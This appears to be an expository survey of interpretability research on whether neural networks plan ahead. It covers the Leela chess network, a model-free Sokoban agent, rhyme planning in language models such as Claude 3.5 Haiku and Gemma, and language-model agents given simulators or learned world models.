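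In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. Counting both players' moves, the rook move is the third. If the network chose the knight move by looking ahead, the activations for h4 should matter before anyone has moved. Jenner and colleagues tested this by *activation patching*, a kind of causal intervention that copies activations from one run of a network into another:

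1. Take a puzzle that the network solves, and make a "corrupted" version by adding, removing or shifting a piece so that the winning move no longer works.
2. Run the network on both positions and save the activations from the corrupted run.
3. Run it on the original again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how much less likely the right move has become.

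*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network could solve but a weaker network couldn't. It used changes to the positions that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to explain the results.

In the tenth layer, patching the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%. This comparison left out the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered.

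Two further experiments supported this result. The network's attention heads pass information between squares, and one head often passed information from the third move's destination to the first's. Cutting this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations. It identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The probe shows that the network contains information about the third move, and the patching and the cut connection show that the network uses it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) has since applied both probing and intervention to networks that work out routes.

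This was strong evidence that a network can represent a future move and use it to choose the present one. But the puzzles were unusually hard, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also examined only the best line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compared it with other lines.

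### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly with the pattern of captures. Evidence for the seventh move was weak. A probe found its destination only slightly more often than in a random network, which suggests this move is near the limit of what the network can represent.

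Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, A and B, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the destination of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that the network compares options by their results. However, the two first moves share nearly all the probability, so making one less likely makes the other more likely. The network might evaluate each line separately and compare them only at its output. That would still be a comparison of predicted results if the scores come from working through the lines.

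Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice works when a rook can reach a certain square, and the rook's square would then matter without any step-by-step calculation. The same attention head seems to do similar work for the third and fifth moves. This fits a reusable procedure better than a separate rule for each position, but the head could also be using a pattern that applies at several depths.

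### Solutions that the network discards

Even if the network looks ahead, the result doesn't always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it skipped its later layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. In 87% of these "forgotten puzzles", the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

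The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination had an unusually large effect, and a probe could find the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. When the researchers altered the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

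This is good evidence that learned preferences for safe play can override a solution, though the intervention did more than restore discarded moves. On a general set of puzzles, it also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the network more aggressive, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices. The intervention added 519 solutions but made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. The last layers are valuable in ordinary play, where the full network was rated about 600 points higher than a version without the final layer.

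When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93% of the visits on average, so the training target did not cause the network's errors. In 97% of these puzzles, the network gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move it chose. A single step of explicit look-ahead, trying both moves on a simulated board and comparing the results, would have been enough to choose correctly in those cases.

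## A Sokoban player trained without a model

Leela's network learned by imitating a search, so any look-ahead inside it might be left over from that search. Guez and colleagues trained a network to play the puzzle game Sokoban without giving it a search to imitate or a model of the game. It learned from reward alone, like the machine with cached values in the five rooms. It still behaves much like a planner, and researchers understand its internal workings well enough to explain how it finds many of its moves.

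### A game with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small maze and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck there, and unless the corner is a target, the level becomes unsolvable. *On Grid Graph Reachability and Puzzle Games* (2023) lists such irreversible pushes among the reasons the game is hard.

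Some mistakes in Sokoban cause problems much later. Suppose a narrow corridor has a target at its entrance, a second target and a box at its far end, and another box just outside. Pushing the outside box onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the far end. The right move is to push that box out of the way first. Chapman's Blockhead never faced this problem because its table had plenty of room.

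### Learning from reward alone

Guez and colleagues used levels on a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The network received a picture of the board and returned a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Training made a move more likely if it led to more reward than the network had estimated, and less likely if it led to less. Training never required the network to predict the next board.

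The player's memory is a grid that matches the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. Each time a layer runs, it updates a square's numbers using the picture and the numbers stored at that square and its neighbours. The weights that control these updates, called *kernels*, are the same for every square. The three layers run three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move.

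Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour, so they looked for three signs of it: handling unfamiliar situations, learning from relatively little data, and doing better with more time to think.

For the first mark, they tested several networks on levels that none of them had seen in training.

| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guez and colleagues' network | 80% | 99% |
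| Large network without memory (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Network that simulates moves with a learned model (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
| Similar network whose memory is not a grid | 5% | 74% |
| Network shaped like a search tree (ATreeC) | 1% | 57% |
| Network shaped like a maze-planning algorithm (VIN) | 12% | 56% |

I2A's reported score was 90% under somewhat different training conditions, still well below the network's 99%. The network also worked with more boxes than there were in its training levels. With seven boxes, its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 34% for I2A.

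To test learning from little data, Guez and colleagues cut the number of training levels from 900,000 to 10,000. The network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer.

The trained network had extra time to compute when it was made to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. The network whose memory is not a grid showed no such gain.

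The first two results make it very unlikely that the network memorised its answers. The gain from thinking time suggests look-ahead more strongly, but extra rounds of computation could also help a network pick out complicated patterns on the current board without representing any future board. Researchers had to examine the network's internal workings to distinguish between these explanations.

### Three conditions for planning

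Thomas Bush and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, after training their own network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and is guided by them. This drops the usual requirement of an explicit model, but the agent still has to predict what its actions lead to.

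#### Forming plans

For every square, Bush and colleagues recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They used the label "never" for either one if it would not happen in the rest of the game. If the agent is going to push a box straight to a target three squares to its right, the box's square and the next two have the push label "right".

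These labels depend on moves the agent hasn't made yet. A probe could read them from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, far better than a similar probe could predict them from the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers hardly helped, so the network evidently stores its plans for a square in that square's own part of memory. Together, the labels usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

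In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on another copy of the network. Their probe predicted the directions of box pushes up to about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

The plans also improve with time. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and read the agent's plan after each round. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the plan came steadily closer to what the agent eventually did.

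They then built levels around the corridor trap described above. The network solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the examples they show, a planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and once it reached the entrance, the plan to block the entrance disappeared. A process that works its way along the corridor would need more time for longer corridors, but pattern recognition alone would not obviously need more, because the trap's layout is the same at every length.

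#### Evaluating plans

The evidence for this condition is mainly selected examples, most of them from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make the plans easy to see. In one, the network first plans to push a box down a corridor, which would cut the agent off from another box, but a few rounds later it replaces this plan with a longer route. In another, it plans to push two boxes to the same target, then revises the plan to send one of them elsewhere.

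The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five, whereas a route planner that searched the updated map would find the shortcut every time. They suggest that the network may treat some plans as finished and stop searching for better ones.

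The examples are persuasive, but they don't show how often the network drops a bad plan, or whether it does so because it predicts a bad result. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues were more doubtful. They distinguished having a plan from *search*, which means producing several plans, scoring them by their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They found good evidence that the network has a plan but could not find a stored value for each candidate plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. Extra thinking time also didn't help the network more on levels where A* had to examine more positions.

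Their copy of the network, however, often gets more time to plan by walking in a circle at the start of a level, before it touches a box. Its plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times. Each step reduces the agent's reward, so the behavior presumably survived training because the better plans outweighed that loss.

#### Being guided by plans

The evidence for this condition is much stronger. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short path, and added the pattern for a direction to the memory of the first square on the long path. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar size. In other levels they redirected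 a box in the same way and succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

They marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. This suggests that the network computes with these patterns rather than merely using them to record a decision made elsewhere.

Interventions worked less well on difficult levels that had not been designed for them. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction of a push and succeeded 49% of the time. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Interventions seemed less likely to work when they would leave a box stuck. That would fit with the network evaluating consequences, but the researchers also point out that they edited only one square, so the rest of the memory still held the old plan.

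### How a path grows

The following year, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, traced much of the process through the network's weights. They treated each of the 32 numbers in each layer as a *channel* with a value for every square on the board, which makes 96 channels in total. The network represents its plan in 59 of them, which they call *path channels*. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

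The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that read the picture start short paths at the boxes, leading away, and at the targets, leading in.
2. Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path mostly turns when it can't continue.
3. Walls, boxes and targets add negative values, which stop a path from running through them.
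4. If a path hits a wall, the negative value spreads back along it and weakens the whole branch. A different direction can then take over at the last junction.
5. Where several directions compete for the same square, each one suppresses the others, and the strongest survives.
6. Further channels pick out the direction at the agent's own square, and the network makes that move.

A simplified equation shows how these steps fit together. Let $R(x)$ be the strength of "push right" at square $x$, and $D(x)$ the strength of "push down". Leaving out most of the network's machinery, each round changes $R(x)$ to

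$$f\,[\,a\,R(\text{left of } x) + b\,R(\text{right of } x) + c\,D(\text{above } x) - k\,D(x) - w(x)\,]$$

where $f$ keeps the result within fixed limits. The term with $a$ extends a path forward: a box pushed right from the square on the left will arrive at $x$ and can keep going. The term with $b$ extends a path backward from a target. The term with $c$, which is smaller, lets a box that comes down from above turn right. The term with $k$ makes the two directions compete, and $w(x)$ is the stop signal from a wall or other obstacle.

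Suppose a path with a strength of 1 reaches a junction where the weights are 0.9 for going straight and 0.4 for turning, so going straight wins. If that branch then hits a wall and a value of −0.7 travels back to the junction, going straight drops to 0.2 and turning wins instead.

The network also needs to represent time, because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. It has separate channels for roughly the next ten steps and for later ones. It stores the second box's direction in a long-term channel, then moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

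Taufeeque and colleagues tested each part of this account by altering the network. When they made the negative values at a wall positive in one large level, the network kept the dead end and drew a path straight through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections between "down" and "right", and both routes stayed active. They also explained why the network, which was trained on small boards, had failed on large ones. Its paths fade before they connect. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag mazes of up to 25×25 squares, whereas it had previously failed above 15×15.

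To check that the plan is stored mainly in the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could work out from the latest picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also tested 37 path channels chosen at random, and the share fell by 41.3%. The non-path channels do contribute something, and the researchers could not label 21 of them.

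### What the comparison measures

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path to a *value function*, the part of a planner that scores each option. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides about the work, they call it "sort of a value function". The "sort of" seems right, because strength reflects predicted results, namely whether a path has connected or been blocked, but not the path's length, even though each step reduces the reward.

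The network usually picks the shortest route because paths grow one square at a time and the shortest one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues removed this advantage by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, each two squares from completion. The network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one because the longer route was stronger when it connected. A planner that adds up distances would have chosen the shorter route.

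This partly reconciles the two studies. Perhaps the 2024 study failed to find a stored value for each plan because the network has none. Instead, the network has strengths spread across the board, which compete until one set of paths is left. Whether this counts as search depends on whether a search must keep its candidates separate and score each as a whole.

### Is it a transition model?

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model. The kernels count as a world model in the sense used for the five rooms, because they encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right unless a wall blocks it. This information applies to every square of every board, and the network uses it to work out positions that no box has reached yet.

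Bush and colleagues had also suggested that the network has an implicit model, but they located it in the memory, where each part corresponds to a square of the board. The kernels are a better candidate because they hold the rule for what follows from a move. The memory holds the current plan, which concerns only the moves the agent is considering.

This model is incomplete, however. It deals with each box separately and never represents the whole board after a move. It also shares weights with the planner, since the weights that describe how a box can move also bias the network toward straight paths over turns. Nobody can give the network an arbitrary move and get back the next state, as they can with MuZero's dynamics function, although someone who has studied the Sokoban network's weights can work out part of the answer.

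One might object that these kernels only spread marks across neighbouring squares, which takes very little knowledge of the world. The small network in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* solves mazes in a similar way. It marks dead ends as bad, works back to each junction, and marks the junction as bad unless one of its branches leads to a goal. The input image shows the walls, so the network has to encode only how squares connect.

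The Sokoban network also gets a lot of help from its input, which shows every wall, so the network never has to remember or infer a map. A single rule about pushing applies across the entire board. Its designers also gave it a memory shaped like the board and updates that pass between neighbouring squares, which suits a game where everything moves one square at a time. The network with a different kind of memory was trained with the same reward and solved only 74% of the levels.

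This shows that Sokoban's transition function is simple and that the network was well placed to learn it, but not that the network can plan without it. Every path the network forms depends on the rule about where a push leads, and when researchers changed the relevant weights or values, the paths changed as the rule predicts. The network therefore plans with a model, even though its training was model-free and didn't explicitly call for one.

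The model has a limited range of uses. Target positions vary between levels, so the network can handle new ones without retraining. But its input can't specify a different sort of goal, such as leaving one target empty or finishing in as few steps as possible, so pursuing one would require retraining.

### Other networks and games

The mechanism doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the same kind of extending kernels in four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and most also had clear competition between directions. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) published the work at a conference, they replaced "a transition model and value function" in the title with the narrower *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

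It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this design. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and in a network like Guez's that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Taufeeque and colleagues add that a different kind of network might learn a different algorithm, and they still can't explain how their network decides when to leave one box and work on another.

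*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, from 2025, studies an agent that searches a large area for food and avoids predators, a less tidy setting than Sokoban. It reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent networks trained without a model, and argues that this behaviour requires no explicit memory modules or world models. The Sokoban network has no explicit world model either, and researchers found its implicit one only by examining its weights.

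## Language models that choose a rhyme early, and agents given a simulator

A language model can't take back a word it has written, just as the Sokoban network can't take back a push. A model writing a couplet could therefore reach the end of the second line with no rhyming word that makes sense there. Choosing the rhyme before writing the line would avoid this, and since 2025 researchers have looked inside language models to see whether they do this. Other researchers have used language models as agents in games and simulated houses, and tested whether the agents do better with a separate world model.

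### One word at a time

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the terms used for the five rooms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition function is trivial, since adding "rabbit" to a text always gives the same text with "rabbit" at the end, but judging where a text can lead is hard.

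The next word sometimes depends on a later one. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the likely noun is "accountant". Training also allows a model to prepare for words further ahead. When the model predicts a token, its attention heads can read the activations stored at earlier positions, so training adjusts those activations to improve later predictions as well as the next one.

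But the pressure to plan may be weak. In ordinary training, the model predicts each word of an existing text from the words before it. If it fails to predict "an", it still gets the correct "an" as input when it predicts the next word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, draw on earlier work to suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure, because they have to continue from a badly chosen word.

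### Rabbit and habit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the team set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected the rhyme to affect only the choice of the last word, with one set of connections favouring words that made sense and another favouring words that rhymed.

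To trace what happened, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million *features*. A feature is a component that tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit", neither of which is in the prompt, were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

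Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original model, a causal intervention like those on game-playing networks:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. The hunger was now "a powerful habit".
- When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.
- When they made the same change at other positions, it had no effect on the last word.

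The target word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated other features that are usually active before comparisons, which raised the probability of the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model used a transition that suited "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, inserting "rabbit" produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, the same feature produced a line ending in "hare", so it may represent the animal as much as the word.

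This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents the end of a line in advance and writes towards it, but it's less clear how often it does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Across all the topics they studied, the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

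### The same couplet, improvised

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The model produced the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well.

They used two tests to decide whether a feature was part of a plan for a later word. First, the feature had to push the model's output towards that word. Second, suppressing the feature early had to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. If a feature had an effect only immediately before the later word appeared, they counted it as improvisation.

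No feature in Gemma passed both tests. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where the rhyming sound combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find something like this in Claude. A correct rhyme alone therefore doesn't show planning, just as a strong chess move alone doesn't show look-ahead.

Gemma did seem to plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the program needs a "1" near its end to refer to that element. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma after the list's name. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. In another task, suppressing the feature for a "2" needed later in a formula made the model switch to an incorrect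 method.

On 60 tasks that it could solve, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. The sorting example has another possible explanation. The request mentions the second element, so the feature for "1" might represent the instruction, and suppressing it might make the model lose track of the task. Because of a similar ambiguity, Nainani and colleagues set aside cases where the target word appears in the prompt.

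### Forward and backward planning

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) distinguish *forward planning*, in which a model represents a later word, from *backward planning*, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it. They tested for both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

To change a planned rhyme, they used *steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations. Suppose a first line ends in "wing" and the goal is to make the second line rhyme with "light". The numbers to add are

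$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is the average activation at the end of many lines with that rhyme. They added $s$ at one position only. One Gemma model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one.

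Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by removing a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then asking the model to finish what was left. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". Nothing in the fragment calls for a rhyme with "brick", so if the model still tends to add a word like "trick", the line was leading up to it. All 23 models chose words with the original rhyme more often than chance. Steering also worked on questions. When a model was steered from an answer like "eye" towards one like "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

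They call implicit planning a universal mechanism, but that claim seems too strong for the rhyming results. In most models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. That word contains the rhyming sound, so steering there may just make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in a different sound. A model that chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would then produce the new rhyme too. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, and steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

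### A rhyme without a route

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning, which requires an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a later word and to write a context in which that word fits. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

On sentences like the one about the accountant, the largest of these models wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Multiplying such features by five corrected many failures, including some in middle-sized models.

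A model could represent a later word without choosing earlier words to fit it. Some smaller models, given a text in which there were 5 dogs and 4 of them left, could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Couplets were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of planning for most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an upcoming line break caused attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the model's representation of that sound towards a new rhyme, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

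They then checked whether the steered line led up to its new rhyme. They gave the model either its original second line or the steered one, without the last word, and steered it towards the new rhyme both times. It produced the new rhyme equally often with either line. Without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even after a line written for the new one. Qwen-3 therefore seems to choose the rhyme early but hardly shapes the line towards it. There were small exceptions, such as a "night" feature that was active before the phrase "in the night".

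Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models and found backward planning in all of them. This may be compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's result. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line points to its rhyme more often than chance, and a slight lead-up in the last few words would be enough to pass. Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test: whether the steered line suits the new rhyme better than the old line does. Their steering also relied on an automatic rule that missed some of the rhyming features, so their result may understate the effect.

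### Information that the model doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined activations at the line break in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from these activations. But in ordinary prose, probes predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

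A probe can find information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's later outputs, but producing them requires no plan.

Ma and Rui therefore also used activation patching, the method that Jenner and colleagues had applied to chess. They replaced the activations at one position in a first line ending in "fright" with those from a line ending in "fear". If the model relies on that position, its second line should now rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

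| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, patching the line break worked at most 7% of the time. Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the information at the line break, although probes could read it in several other models. In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from the rhyming word to the line break about halfway through the network, and five attention heads carry most of it. The other models take the sound directly from the rhyming word each time they use it. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between 67% and 7% is large.

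Even in Gemma 3 27B, the line break may hold only a copy of the rhyme sound. Claude's features at the line break, by contrast, represented particular words that were not in the prompt, so the model had already used the sound to find candidate endings. The original Claude study is therefore the strongest evidence of planning among the couplet experiments.

### Is a target word a plan?

A thermostat has a target and Brooks's robot Allen had a destination, but neither compared options. A language model that holds the word "rabbit" and writes towards it could also have a target without comparing options.

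Claude 3.5 Haiku does more than a thermostat. Its "rabbit" feature represents part of an absent state, a text that ends in that word, and changing the feature changes the line. It's less clear whether the model compares options by their results. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to use "habit" instead, which resembles the competing paths in the Sokoban network. But in that network, a path's strength partly reflected predicted results. Nobody has shown that the model chose "rabbit" by predicting what line each word would allow. "Rabbit" may just have had a stronger association with carrots.

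The model could also compare options later, once the target is fixed. It still has to choose each word on the way, and "like" leads naturally to "a starving rabbit". Choosing "like" for that reason would be planning in the ordinary sense, even with a single target, as in the inductive planning of active inference agents. Training might instead have linked "rabbit" directly to similes, so that the model favours "like" without calculating where it leads. Both explanations predict that suppressing "rabbit" will make "like" less likely, so the experiments so far can't show which is right.

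A test with a made-up word might help, though none of these studies tried one. Researchers could tell a model that accountants in a certain story are called "blents", then ask it to complete the sentence about financial records. A model that relied on a stored link from the idea of an accountant to "an" would use the wrong article, while one that first worked out the coming noun would switch to "a" at once.

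### An exact copy of the world

A language model completes a couplet in a few words, and nothing else changes the text as it writes. Agents built from language models may act for dozens of steps in surroundings they don't control, so they need some way to anticipate what an action will do. Researchers have let agents call a simulator, paired them with a second model that predicts the next observation, trained them to write out predicted states, and had them write their own predictive programs.

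Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested the simplest case, in which the simulator is an exact copy of the environment. At each step, the agent chose an action and whether to carry it out in the real environment or in the copy. Trying it in the copy added the result to the agent's record and changed nothing else. Some agents weren't told about the copy, some could use it, and some had to. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a house, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Sokoban.

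The copy was always right, so even a simple search program could have used it to find good moves. Yet most of the language models did worse on average when they had access to it, by up to 5%. GPT-5 and its smaller version were exceptions. There was plenty of room for improvement, since GPT-5 without the copy succeeded on 47% of tasks overall and 6% of Sokoban levels.

Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and within the GPT family the larger models used it less. When agents did use it, they often simulated only one future instead of comparing several, or rejected the result in favor of their own reasoning. Even with a perfect simulator, an agent has to decide which actions to try and how to interpret the results. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use a simulator better.

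### When predictions help or mislead

A simulator is rarely exact outside an experiment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, studied agents that receive fallible predictions. The agent proposes an action, a language model predicts what the agent would observe next, and the agent can then revise the action. The same model served as both agent and predictor.

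The experiments used two text environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). An agent had five tries at each task, with up to 30 steps per try, and the task counted as solved if any try succeeded. The table shows success rates for one of the two agent designs tested.

| Predictions the agent sees | ALFWorld, Gemma 4 26B | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | ScienceWorld, Gemma 4 26B | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 mini |
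| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| RAWM, based on similar past cases | 22% | 42% | 43% | 58% |
| ITP, imagining a variable number of steps | 25% | 39% | 34% | 60% |
| WorldEvolver, every prediction | 25% | 43% | 47% | 62% |
| WorldEvolver, confident predictions only | 26% | 51% | 52% | 63% |

RAWM and ITP are earlier methods. Across both agent designs, they left the agent worse off than no predictions in 15 of 16 comparisons. WorldEvolver is Zhang and colleagues' own method. It keeps a record of what happened after earlier actions and draws general rules from its mistakes. It can also hide predictions in which it has little confidence. For a prediction of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, its confidence is

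$$q = (p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the confidence is about 0.78. The agent receives the prediction only if this number reaches a set threshold.

With this filter, agents given WorldEvolver's predictions did better than agents given none in six of eight comparisons, including all four with Gemma. The results for GPT-5.4 mini were mixed, and the differences could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model can already infer what most actions will do. The same model produces both the predictions and the actions, so the predictions can add little except the recorded experience and extra computation.

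More accurate predictions did not reliably lead to better decisions. When Zhang and colleagues erased WorldEvolver's record before each new sequence of actions, the share of its predictions on ScienceWorld that were exactly right fell from 52% to 21%. When they erased the record before each task in a similar test of the agents, the success rate fell by only about one percentage point, though the agents could still build up a record over their five tries. A wrong prediction also does harm only if it changes the agent's action and the agent can't recover.

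### Writing out the future

An agent can also write its predictions into its own reasoning. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a model can easily imitate this without predicting well. After training on examples that contained a look-ahead section, a small model wrote plausible futures that had little to do with what happened next. The researchers call this the *format-capability gap*.

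They had more success by starting earlier. They took a large collection of recorded action sequences and inserted a summary of what came later before some of the actions, so that the model learned to predict the outcome and then act. After some training on the format, they used reinforcement learning to reward predictions whose key terms later came true. They also rewarded realistic estimates of success. If the agent gives a probability $q$ of success, and $I$ is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, this reward is

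$$I - (q - I)^2$$

An agent that predicts a 90% chance of success scores 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. If it predicts 50%, it scores 0.75 or −0.25, so an overconfident agent loses more when it fails. A model with 2 billion parameters did better at search and mathematics after this training than after the alternatives tested.

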